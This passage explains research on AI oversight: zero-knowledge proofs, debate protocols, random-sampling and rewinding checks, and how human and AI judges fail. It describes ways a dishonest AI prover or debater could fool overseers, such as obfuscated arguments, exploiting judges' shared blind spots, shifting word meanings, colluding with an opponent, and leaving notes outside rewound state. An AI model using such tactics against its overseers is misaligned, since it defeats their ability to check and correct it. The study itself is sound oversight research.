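2. The program behaves just as it would if the overwritten table were real. With that table the claim is true and 101 is a witness, so completeness requires the verifier to accept, with high probability.
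3. The verifier's own queries go to the real table, where the claim is false. Soundness requires it to reject, with high probability.
4. The tables differ only in row 101. A verifier that never reads that row gets the same messages and the same answers in both cases, so it makes the same decision in both.
5. Since the two decisions must usually differ, the verifier must usually read row 101. To do that it has to send the label 101, which is the witness.

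Limiting the cheat's computing power is no defence, because the cheat does hardly more work than an honest prover.

The verifier must read the witness row even when the prover is honest, so honest provers cannot keep their secrets. The verifier cannot tell an honest run from a cheat, because a table with row 101 overwritten looks like any other table with a single row of zeros. Before the overwriting, row 101 could have held any of the seven patterns other than 000, so seven different real tables lead to the same overwritten one. The chance that a random table with three columns has exactly one row of zeros is (7/8)⁷, about 0.39, and seven eighths of that is the 0.34 calculated above.

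Chiesa and colleagues turn this into an inequality. Let α be the chance that the verifier rejects a true claim from an honest prover, β the chance that it accepts a false claim, and ε the chance that someone with the verifier's notes can produce a witness. Then

α + β + ε ≥ (1 − 1/2ᵐ)^(2ᵐ).

For large m the right-hand side is about 0.37, so if α and β are each 0.01, ε must be at least about 0.35. The argument counts only leaks from tables with exactly one row of zeros, which make up about 37% of all large tables. So when there is a single witness, the protocol reveals it about 95% of the time. A designer can reduce the leak only by accepting a protocol that is often wrong.

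### Why a second debater does not help

A second prover can save the judge's time, but Chiesa and colleagues show that it doesn't make privacy possible, whichever way the designer distributes the secret.

Giving the witness to both debaters and hiding it only from the verifier can't guarantee that it stays secret. A debate has to work whichever debater is dishonest, and a dishonest debater who holds an employee's medical records can send them to the employer. The rules of the debate can't prevent this, because a dishonest debater can ignore them. Chiesa and colleagues note that in an earlier formal version of debate, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the prover announces the witness at the start. That makes sense if the witness is a solution the verifier ought to have, but it doesn't keep the witness secret from the verifier.

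The other option is to give the witness only to the debater who defends the claim. The witness then has to stay hidden from the opponent and the verifier together, since they might cooperate. Those two can be treated as a single party that runs both their programs together and announces the verifier's decision, which turns the debate into an ordinary protocol with one prover. This protocol is complete and sound because the debate was, and if the debate hid the witness, so does the protocol. But no protocol with all three properties exists for the table, so no such debate exists either.

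This step requires the honest opponent's program to be efficient, because the combined verifier has to run it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover debates in which the honest opponent needs more than polynomial time. AI systems have limited computing power, so that gap is unlikely to help an overseer.

### Signed answers

The impossibility proof works because the verifier can confirm an answer only by asking the question itself. Chiesa and colleagues avoid this limitation by having the judge sign each answer.

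In a digital signature scheme, a signer uses a secret key to sign any message and publishes a matching verification key that anyone can use to check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message. When the AI system asks the physician a question q, the physician returns the answer a with a signature on the pair (q, a). The employer can then confirm that the answer came from the physician without asking the physician. In the table example, the cheat who overwrites row 101 has no valid signatures for the zeros it invented.

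The simplest protocol would have the AI system send the employer all the questions, answers and signatures. That would be sound, but the questions contain the medical facts. So the AI system keeps this record to itself and proves the following statement in zero knowledge:

"I hold records w and a list of questions, answers and signatures. The check, run on x and w, sends exactly these questions and accepts when it receives these answers. Every signature is valid."

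A program can verify this statement from the records and the list without consulting the physician. It is therefore an ordinary NP claim, and the methods of the last section apply.

The words "I hold" are essential, as they are in a proof of inference. For any false answer, some string of digits would pass as the physician's signature, although nobody without the key could find it. The AI system therefore has to prove that it has the list, not just that one exists. This means that an extractor, a procedure that reruns the prover from saved states, could recover the list from it. If the claim is false, the recovered list must contain a validly signed answer that the physician never gave. Anyone who could produce such a list could forge signatures, and the signature scheme rules that out.

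The protocol also saves the verifier's time. The employer contacts the physician only to obtain the verification key, and the employer's work grows very slowly with the length of the check. The AI system asks the physician about as many questions as the check requires. In the paper's simple version, a cheat might pass a single session up to three times in four, so the parties repeat the session. The chance of passing 128 sessions in a row is at most about 10⁻¹⁶.

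The protocol is an argument, as defined in the last section. It keeps the records secret permanently, but it is sound only if a cheating prover cannot forge signatures or break a hash function, which computes short fingerprints of data.

Chiesa and colleagues disclose that they wrote the impossibility proof for a single prover themselves. For the extension to debate and the protocol with signatures, they came up with the ideas, guided AI systems in writing the first drafts of the proofs, and then checked and revised those drafts.

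### Trusting the signer

The signer has to see every question. In the medical case this may be acceptable, because an occupational physician would normally see the records anyway. The drug company has more to lose, because its laboratory needs a sample of the molecule, from which a chemist can work out the structure. The protocol hides the structure from the business partner but not from the laboratory, which has to keep the secret as well as report its results honestly. If the oracle is a database or another AI model, trusted hardware could run it and sign the output, but then everyone has to trust the hardware.

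A signature shows that the physician gave an answer, not that the answer was right. In the mathematical model, each question has one answer, and the signer reuses the same signature if the question comes up again. A real physician, however, might answer the same question differently on different days, so an AI system that could keep asking might collect only the answers that suited it. An overseer would need a rule against asking twice or a log of every question, and the zero-knowledge proof would have to cover that rule or log as well.

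### What has to be seen, and by whom

The impossibility theorem shows that no private protocol works for every check and every judge, but some checks can still be done privately. Suppose that the physician's judgment depends only on which of 40 medical categories a record falls into, and that a program can assign records to categories. The employer can ask the physician about all 40, so the questions reveal nothing about the employee's record. The AI system can then prove in zero knowledge that the record belongs to one of the approved categories, without revealing which. This fails when there are too many possible questions to ask, as with long case histories or molecules.

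Human judgments also follow patterns. Two patients with nearly identical records will usually get the same verdict, whereas neighbouring rows of the table are unrelated. This matters because an impossibility proved with a random oracle may disappear when the parties can exploit the inner workings of whatever they are consulting. Bennett and Gill hypothesized that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds when there is no oracle. Chang and colleagues refuted this with the result described above, that single-prover interactive proofs fall short of PSPACE for almost all oracles but reach it with no oracle.

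A designer who wants to use that loophole has to find a regularity in physicians' judgments, show that it is reliable, and build a protocol on it. Given the theorem, anyone who promises private oversight based on human judgment must for now explain what makes it possible. That might be a signature, a short list of questions, or a known pattern in the answers.

An AI system doesn't have to explain itself even when the check depends on human judgment. The verifier obtains the witness from the proof. A verifier that learns the label 101 doesn't learn how the prover found it, and there is no reason why that row is all zeros, because the entries are random. The same is true in the more realistic cases. If an employer ended up with the employee's blood tests and scans, the employee would lose their privacy, and the employer might still have no idea why the physician thought the employee fit. The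 business partner would have the structure of a molecule, which is extremely valuable, but no explanation of why the molecule binds to its target.

The case is different if the witness is the AI system's reasoning. An overseer might adopt the check "a competent expert would accept the AI system's argument for this answer". Here w is the argument and the expert is the oracle. If the verifier had to question the expert about the argument, it would need the text, so the AI system could not keep its stated reasoning from the verifier. The verifier still might not understand the argument, because it could forward a hundred pages to the expert without following any of them.

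With signatures, the expert reads the argument and signs a verdict, and the AI system proves in zero knowledge that it holds a signed approval. The verifier need not see the argument. The fourth step in the last section, that an overseer can rely on an answer without seeing the reasoning, therefore also holds for checks that depend on human judgment, if the overseer trusts the signer. Unlike in the colouring protocol, a person has examined some of the evidence, but how much they see depends on the check. A single physician might sign an answer to one question about the whole case, or 200 specialists might each sign an answer to a narrow question about one test result. The proof would be equally valid in both cases, but in the second only the AI system would have seen the whole case.

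## How much reasoning do proposed oversight schemes show, and who chooses it?

In most schemes for scalable oversight, as in the one with 200 specialists, no one person sees most of the case, though usually this is to save the judge's time, not to protect privacy. The judge sees a small part of the AI system's reasoning, chosen by the AI systems arguing the case, by an opponent, or at random, depending on the scheme.

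### Debate shows one line of argument

Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about a claim. Alice has three possible arguments for it, and Bob has three possible replies to each, so there are nine possible debates, but the judge reads only one argument and one reply. If the claim is true, at least one of Alice's arguments has no good reply, and she uses it. If the claim is false, Bob has a good reply to whichever argument she uses, and he gives it.

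When Alice wins, the judge infers from Bob's choice of reply that his other two would have failed too, because a capable opponent who wanted to win would have used a better reply if he had one. Nothing the judge has read shows this, so if Bob is weak or secretly helping Alice, the judge may read the same words and be wrong.

The number of statements the judge never sees grows quickly with the length of the debate. With six turns and three options at each turn, there are 729 possible debates containing 1,092 different statements, and the judge reads six of those statements. Irving and colleagues say that the whole tree of possible arguments is the reason for the right answer, and that one path through it, chosen by strong opponents, is evidence about the rest.

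"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge now has a good reason to choose Bali and has learnt something about passports, but neither debater has mentioned the beaches or the weather. The rules encourage this narrowness by making a debater lose if they abandon one argument for another, because otherwise the debate would branch and become too long to judge.

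The same narrowing could let a judge settle a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that a particular lemma contains a mistake. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow their disagreement until it concerns one small inference. In the paper's example, the debaters agree on three statements about "free functors" and "left adjoints" and dispute a fourth. Someone who has never met these terms could still see that the fourth follows from the other three, and so settle the dispute without learning what the theorem says.

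Irving and colleagues intend debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. They say it is enough for a trained system to give its opening answer without holding the debate. The person using the system might then see no reasoning.

### Six pixels from a handwritten digit

The paper's only experiment, from 2018, used pictures instead of words. The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge, up to a total of four or six. The judge was a small neural network already trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The debaters were search programs that could try out their moves on the judge.

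| How the judge got its pixels | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| From debaters, and the liar could change its story | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| From debaters, and the liar had to name its digit at the start | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The percentages show how often the correct digit won. A judge shown six pixels saw less than 1% of the image. The judge was right much more often when two opponents chose the pixels than when they were chosen at random, even though one opponent was trying to mislead it. Requiring the liar to commit to a digit raised accuracy more than showing two extra pixels did. The test was also demanding for the honest opponent, because the researchers let the liar try all nine wrong digits on each image and counted its best result.

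The rules also affected which lies worked. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest debater could have refuted "this is an 8" by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but Irving and colleagues allowed debaters to reveal only pixels with ink. The researchers think this restriction probably explains the pattern.

The experiment is small and leaves out a large part of the problem. A debater could choose which pixel to show but could not lie about its value, whereas a debater who uses words can say false things.

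### One step out of a million

The original theory of debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Real AI systems don't, and an honest debater might need far more time to refute a lie than a dishonest one needs to invent it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs only slightly more computing time than the task itself took, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

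In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, her opponent Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Bob therefore chooses which part of the reasoning the judge sees. Even if the reasoning has a million steps, a person may have to make only one judgment.

Nothing in this protocol is secret. Bob has the whole transcript, and the judge can look up any part of it. The judge skips the other 999,999 steps only because there is no need to read them. An overseer who wanted to understand the answer could read the rest after the debate.

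The researchers also designed a protocol for judgments that people often disagree about. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of people would agree that its method is flawed. If Bob challenges her estimate, human raters judge the method, and Alice wins if the share who agree that it is flawed is close enough to her estimate.

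The number of human judgments in this protocol does not grow with the length of the reasoning, but it can still be too large to collect. It depends on K, which measures how far a small shift in people's opinions could move the final result. If K is 1, meaning the result moves no more than the opinions do, the published formula requires about 20 million judgments on the disputed step. Proofs of this kind often use generous constants, so a practical version might need far fewer.

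Both protocols also need an honest opponent who can find the mistake. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate, but without human judges. The system would accept Alice's answer unless Bob objected.

### Letting chance choose

Chen and colleagues wanted a scheme that didn't depend on having an honest AI system. Their simplest version works as follows:

1. The AI system carries out the whole task and lists every question that it would have put to the human judge, with the answer it expects. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, after which it can reveal single entries but cannot change them.
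2. It proves that the task, carried out with the answers on the list, leads to the result it has claimed. The verifier can check this without a human judge.
3. The verifier picks some entries at random. The AI system reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the judge.

The scheme works only if the task is robust, meaning a small share of wrong answers would not change the result. Suppose the result can be false only if more than 10% of the answers on the list are wrong. If the result is false, each random check has more than a 10% chance of finding an error, and 44 checks have less than a 1% chance of finding none, whether the list has a thousand entries or a million.

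The AI system wrote the whole list, but it can't choose which entries the judge will see, and it has to send the fingerprint before it learns which ones they are. If it could choose the 44 entries, it would choose correct ones.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depended on every answer would mean little. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority view of several people. This would help less with tasks involving, for example, a long contract, where one small error can matter a great deal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions.

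Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and is acceptable only if every passage is. Five people judge each passage, and the majority decides. To get one bad passage accepted, an AI system has to falsify only three of the 5,000 answers. The verifier would have to check about 3,900 answers at random to have a 99% chance of finding a false one. Asking more people doesn't make the task robust, because one bad passage is still enough to spoil the contract. Random checks are much better suited to a task such as estimating the overall quality of a translation, where no single sentence decides the result.

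An overseer who trusts neither AI system can use random checks, but they will often miss a single fatal error. If the overseer can count on one capable and honest opponent in a debate, that opponent could point straight to the error, and the judge would have to read only that passage.

### Training a prover to reveal less

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, designed a scheme that, unlike those discussed so far, tries to keep the rest of the reasoning secret. One practical reason they give is that someone who can ask a model enough questions may be able to build a copy of it.

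In their basic scheme, the prover and the verifier are both neural networks, and they learn how to question and answer each other through training. Nobody writes the protocol by hand. The zero-knowledge version adds two more networks:

- A second verifier questions the prover and tries to produce conversations that nobody could have made up without the prover's help.
- A simulator knows the right answer but cannot talk to the prover. It tries to imitate those conversations.

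Training penalises the prover whenever the simulator's imitations differ from the real conversations, so the prover has an incentive to say only what the simulator could have said. This applies the definition of zero knowledge directly, with a trained network in place of the mathematical simulator. The researchers proved that if a problem has a zero-knowledge proof, training that reaches a suitable equilibrium, where no network can do better by changing its behaviour, will have found one.

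They tested the idea by having the system decide whether two graphs of about ten vertices each were the same apart from their vertex labels. As they increased the penalty, the gap between the real and simulated conversations tended to shrink, though they describe the correlation as only roughly negative.

This is much weaker than a cryptographic guarantee, because the experiment measured leakage only to the verifier the researchers had trained. If that verifier was bad at getting information out of the prover, the gap would look small even if a better verifier could have learnt a great deal. Hammond and Adam-Day say their methods should not yet be taken as guaranteeing safety.

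Their other experiment measured how accurately a GPT-4o-mini model, helped by a stronger GPT-4o model, could decide whether a short program did what its description said. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After training, the best schemes were around 11% more accurate than a verifier that had learnt to do the task alone. But when the researchers changed the training method to stop verifiers from rejecting too many programs, the lone verifier also became much more accurate, so some of the original advantage probably came from the training method rather than the conversation.

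In this scheme, the overseer sets the size of the penalty, and the prover learns what to leave out. An overseer who cared more about understanding the prover than protecting it could set the penalty to zero.

### Running the prover again

Cryptographers usually assume that the prover is a stranger on another computer, but an AI system often runs on a machine that its overseer controls. The overseer can save the system's state, ask a question, then restore that state and ask a different question, and the system will have no memory of the first one.

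This is enough to defeat the colouring protocol. The overseer saves the prover's state after it has sent the locked boxes for a round, asks about one edge, restores the state, and repeats this for each of the other edges. The boxes are the same every time, so on a graph with 100 edges the overseer opens every box within 100 questions and learns the complete colouring.

This is what an extractor does. Cryptographers normally use extractors only as a device in proofs, but an overseer with a saved copy could run one. This would also test the claim better. A cheating prover passes an ordinary round at least some of the time, but is certain to fail if the overseer checks every edge against the same set of boxes.

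In the scheme where a physician signs answers about an employee's medical records, the employer could recover the records if it ran the AI system on its own machine. It could use an extractor that rewinds the system, but in practice it could just read the records from the machine's memory. The scheme protects the employee only if the AI system runs somewhere the employer doesn't control, such as a clinic.

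An extractor recovers only what a prover must be able to reveal in order to succeed in the protocol. In the colouring protocol, it recovers the colouring but not the method the prover used to find it. An overseer who rewinds a chatbot and asks it a thousand times how it reached an answer gets a thousand statements, any of which might be false.

### Rewinding as a way to catch lies

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses saved states to make a single AI system easier to check, not to uncover secrets. It starts from a standard kind of proof in which the prover writes a very long record of its computation and the verifier reads only a few entries. But a dishonest prover might not write the record at all. It could wait for each question and make up an entry that fits its earlier answers.

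Most practical systems have the prover send a fingerprint of the record in advance, so that it cannot adjust one answer to fit another. Guan and colleagues instead have the verifier restore the prover to the same saved state before each question. The prover then has to answer every question as if it were the first, so its possible answers amount to a fixed record even if it never wrote one down.

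Brown-Cohen and colleagues had used a similar idea, which they call cross-examination. A judge questions separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other, much as detectives question two suspects in separate rooms, or questions a single model after removing the earlier messages from its context.

Like the scheme by Chen and colleagues, the new one requires a robust task and checks a random sample of the human judgments. It uses no cryptography, so it would still be sound against an AI system that could break any code. The verifier also has less work. Once it has read the task description, its work for each new case depends mainly on the length of the question and answer and on how robust the task is.

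In an experiment, the researchers used the 2018 digit classifier in place of a human judge. The task was to show the classifier many different random sets of six pixels from one image and report whether it chose a particular digit for more than half of them. The largest version used 2²⁶ sets, or about 67 million, but the verifier needed a median of only about 76 queries to the classifier. The median stayed between 74 and 80 for every size from 256 sets upwards.

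The number of checks stays the same because it depends on robustness, not size. On these images, a false result typically required about 31% of the answers to be wrong. One random check would miss the errors 69% of the time, but 77 checks would all miss them less than once in two trillion tries.

These results measure the resources the scheme uses and give little evidence of how well it would work on a realistic task. The researchers chose images for which the task was robust and report runs with honest provers, so the protection against dishonest ones comes from the theorem. They also point out that for such a simple task the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover, by sampling about as many sets of pixels itself. The prover took about 60 times as long as it would have taken just to do the task, and their accounting leaves out saving and restoring its state.

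The guarantee fails if the prover can store anything in a place that the overseer does not rewind. An AI agent that can write to a shared file, send a message or use an outside service could leave itself a note about the questions it has already answered. The saved state must also include any random numbers that the prover uses. These conditions are much easier to meet for a model in a sealed environment than for an agent working on the open internet.

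### A secret that survives rewinding

The attack on the colouring protocol works because the prover keeps the same shuffle when the overseer changes the question. Canetti, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (2000) that a prover can prevent such attacks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, every NP claim has a proof that stays zero knowledge even if the verifier can reset the prover any number of times and make it reuse the same random numbers.

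In outline, the colouring protocol needs two changes. The verifier must first choose its edge and send the choice in a locked box. The prover must compute its shuffle from that locked box, using a secret key and a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. After the prover sends its own boxes, the verifier unlocks its choice, and the prover opens the two boxes at the ends of that edge.

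If the verifier resets the prover and sends the same locked choice, it gets the same shuffle and sees the same two colours. To ask about a different edge, it has to send a different locked choice, and the prover then produces a new shuffle. The verifier therefore never sees two edges from the same shuffle, however often it resets the prover. The change doesn't help a cheating prover, because the prover can't see the verifier's chosen edge until after sending its boxes.

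This protocol cannot have an ordinary extractor. Such an extractor recovers the witness only by resetting the prover and asking it questions, and the protocol is designed to prevent exactly that. A designer who wants the overseer to be able to recover the witness this way must therefore choose a different protocol.

Resettable zero knowledge protects a secret only from someone who asks the prover questions. An overseer with full control of the machine could also read its memory, copy the secret key or replace the prover's program. These powers may reveal less about an AI model than about an ordinary program. An overseer can read a medical record stored as text, but nobody can yet examine a neural network's internal numbers and work out everything it has learnt.

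### How far the designer can choose

The designer of each scheme decides how much the judge sees by setting the number of pixels, the size of the random sample or the penalty for leaking information. An overseer can usually ask for more without making the check less reliable, for example by opening the rest of a list, reading the steps that nobody disputed, or restoring a saved state and asking about something else. This takes more of the judge's time and, in some cases, reduces somebody's privacy.

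Designers have less freedom to reduce what the judge sees. If the check depends on human judgment and nobody signs the answers, the impossibility theorem means that some claims cannot be certified reliably without revealing the witness.

Designers are also limited in how much reasoning they can demand. The AI system writes the transcript, so it chooses which argument to present, and that argument need not describe how it found the answer. The protocols by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the AI system can write out its reasoning in steps that people could check with enough time and care. The researchers warn that very capable systems may carry out computations that people could not check from any transcript of manageable length. They leave open whether any form of debate could check such a computation while giving the honest side an efficient way to win.

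## Why does a natural-language explanation not behave like a cryptographic proof?

The schemes in the last section treat the human judge as an oracle, which always gives the same answer to the same question. But what AI systems write affects real judges' answers. Suppose the AI system that assesses an employee writes to her employer: "She has had no blackouts since she changed her medication, so she is fit to work at heights." Like a proof, the sentence is meant to make the reader confident in a conclusion, but it lacks almost every property that makes a zero-knowledge proof trustworthy.

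| | The colouring protocol | A written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim** | A statement about a graph, which a program can check | A sentence that two readers may take differently |
| **The chance that a false claim passes** | At most 0.99 a round for a graph with 100 edges, whoever the prover is | Unknown, and probably higher for a more skilful writer |
| **The effect of repeating the check** | The chances multiply | The next reader may make the same mistake |
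| **What the reader learns beyond the claim** | Nothing, as the simulator shows | Often a good deal, with no agreed way to measure it |

### Words that can change their meaning

The employer might take "fit to work at heights" to cover a night shift on a mast, when the system's statement was meant to cover only an hour a day on a fenced platform. "No blackouts" might or might not include the time she nearly fainted. The colouring protocol prevents such shifts because its commitments are binding, so the prover can't change a colour after committing to it. A writer can much more easily change what a word was supposed to mean.

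In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of debate in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Dishonest debaters would say something ambiguous early on and later claim to have meant whatever suited them. They also made claims that were each correct but together gave a false impression. Their opponents could not attack that impression because the rules let them pursue only one claim at a time.

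The researchers devised remedies for both tricks. To establish what a statement meant, an opponent can cross-examine a saved copy of the debater that made it. To counter false impressions, each round also includes the question of which answer looks better given everything said so far. Because ordinary sentences often have no clear truth value, the researchers also had debaters argue about which of two answers is better, rather than whether claims are true. This makes debates easier to judge, but it is a weaker standard than soundness, since the better of two answers can still be false.

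### Twenty readers with one blind spot

Suppose each round of a protocol lets a false claim through half the time. If the rounds are independent, a false claim passes all 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

Now suppose that 20 people read an explanation, and they all miss the same kind of mistake but catch every other kind. If half of all false explanations contain only that kind, each reader is fooled half the time, just as in each round of the protocol. But all 20 readers accept the same explanations, so the panel is fooled half the time too.

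Most real cases probably lie in between. Let b be the share of false explanations that fall in the shared blind spot, and suppose each of n readers independently misses half of the others. Then a false explanation gets past everyone with probability

b + (1 − b)/2ⁿ.

If b is 5%, the result stays above 5% no matter how many readers there are, and nobody knows what b is for people reading AI explanations. Soundness also has to hold against every prover, and a prover that knew the blind spot could put all its errors there, making b equal to 1.

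An AI system doesn't need to intend this. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, an AISI paper about using AI systems to do safety research, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. They also expect AI systems to make some mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers may not think to look for. Using several AI systems as reviewers may not help much, because systems with shared weights, training data or training methods are likely to make the same mistakes.

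*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It compares one automated judge with a jury of three language models on 83 cases in which the judge was confidently wrong. The jury gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. If the jurors had been independent and each right 80% of the time, a majority would have been right in about 74 of the 83. Some of these shared answers may have been correct, though, because the reference answer is sometimes wrong when all four models disagree with it.

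Debate can make panels of people more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had groups judge debates between AI systems. With weighted voting, people's accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of the researchers' methods for combining AI judges significantly improved the group's accuracy, even with more judges. In discussion panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, as one would expect if diverse judges share fewer blind spots.

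*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, suggests allowing for human error in the debate. Alice defends a claim, and Bob may overrule the judge on a small share of questions, ε, so Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many errors, wherever they occur. It is hard to decide which set of questions ε should be measured over. If people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, and trained debaters learn to ask only the kind people get wrong, the judge will be wrong every time. Someone also has to choose ε without knowing the right answers. A reply below the post suggests collecting much more careful judgments to estimate it, or raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it a little.

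### What the reader could have worked out alone

Whether a proof is zero-knowledge depends on what the verifier could have produced without it. This has an exact meaning when the verifier is a program, but no agreed meaning when the verifier is a person. A person might work out more in a week than in an hour, and more with a search engine than without one. A designer would have to choose a person, a time limit and a set of tools before asking whether an explanation revealed more than that person could have worked out without it.

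The letter about the employee reveals that she has had blackouts and takes medication, which the employer could not have inferred from the conclusion. Stricter wording would help, but if the system writes three lines about one employee and three pages about another, the employer can guess which has the longer medical history.

Similarly, experimenters can't tell whether an explanation helped unless they know how people would have done without it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The original researchers had credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. The reanalysis found that people could have achieved some of the improvement simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer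 to the rest. On factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right, perhaps because they kept going when a question was hard for them. The simpler strategy will help less as models learn more, because people will know fewer things that the model doesn't.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate is supposed to protect the judge from persuasive writing by giving an opponent a reason to expose false claims. This works only if the opponent can find the flaws in those claims. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often build "obfuscated arguments", whose flaws neither side could locate.

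They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it has none picks some number X and argues:

1. The number has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. So it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that step 1 or step 2 must be false but cannot tell which. If she attacks one, the dishonest debater splits that step's range in two and makes the same argument again. If she could always tell whether the number had a factor below X, she could find its smaller prime in about a thousand such steps, and so break the code that the number was designed to test.

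Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They found less obvious cases in physics debates about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In the method they describe, a debater chooses a subclaim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the subclaim is true, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. After ten independent subclaims, a wrong answer typically rests on about five false statements, and the debater does not know which ones are false.

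A judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. When researchers mapped out two honest arguments, they had reached about 30 statements with less than half of the argument written down, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater. If an argument depends on 100 independent steps, 99% confidence in each gives only 37% confidence in the conclusion. So whether or not a long argument is honest, the judge sees steps that all look fine, one debater who says the argument is sound, and another who says there must be a mistake somewhere.

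Alice avoids this problem in the last section's protocol by writing out every step of her argument, but for a software change, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

### Making Alice find Bob's mistakes

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, shift the burden of finding errors from Bob to Alice. Bob no longer has to say where the flaw is, only how likely each statement is to be true:

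1. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the next claim, and they start again. A human judge settles the last one.

Alice gains points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error and loses points when she gets it wrong. In the last round, Bob's error is the gap between his probability and the judge's verdict. In earlier rounds, it is any inconsistency between his new probabilities and the one he gave before.

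Suppose that Alice makes ten subclaims and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one for the judge and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. A more general result has been proved: whatever Alice does, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from profiting by dishonesty and needs an amount of computation described as comparable to hers. He may in fact need far more, since the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten.

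Honest arguments must meet a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. If eight of 12 studies find that a drug works, reversing any two of those eight removes the majority. When the two are chosen at random, each of the eight is reversed with probability 1/4, but the conclusion changes every time, so ρ is 4. If a contract has 1,000 passages and is acceptable only if every passage is, reversing the judgment of one passage chosen at random changes each judgment with probability 1/1,000 and changes the conclusion every time, so ρ is 1,000.

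The method takes less effort than reading a whole argument only when ρ is small. The protocol rejects arguments that are true but too unstable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as a loss of usefulness, not of safety. Even a stable argument may earn Alice very little. When ρ is 4 and there are five levels of subclaims below the main claim, the theorem guarantees her an average of only 1/4,096 of a point, though the last round alone can change her score by up to a point.

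Barnes doubts that the new protocol changes much. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the researchers' summary of the work, she says that it doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She had asked how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and an overseer could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Irving agrees that the practical question is open, and adds that the method needs Alice and Bob to have similar abilities because a much stronger Alice could hide things from Bob.

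The summary also points out that enough independent evidence can make an argument stable. But someone has to judge whether the evidence is independent, and people may share a blind spot about that too.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how the researchers had defined stability, and three of the paper's authors later found and corrected the error. The mistake got into a public version even though mathematicians write proofs far more carefully than people write most explanations.

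### How well people judge

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In one condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In the other, a single copy argued for one answer, which was as likely to be false as true. Participants could ask questions in both conditions. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas with a single adviser it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

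The figures for the single adviser allow a rough comparison with completeness and soundness. Judges ended up agreeing with the adviser about 84% of the time when it argued for the true answer and about 63% of the time when it argued for the false one. These percentages are averages over many claims, and some false claims may convince nearly everybody, so consulting more judges may not expose them. If the percentages applied to every claim and judges were independent, an overseer could consult 200 judges, accept an answer only if at least 74% of them were convinced, and almost never be wrong.

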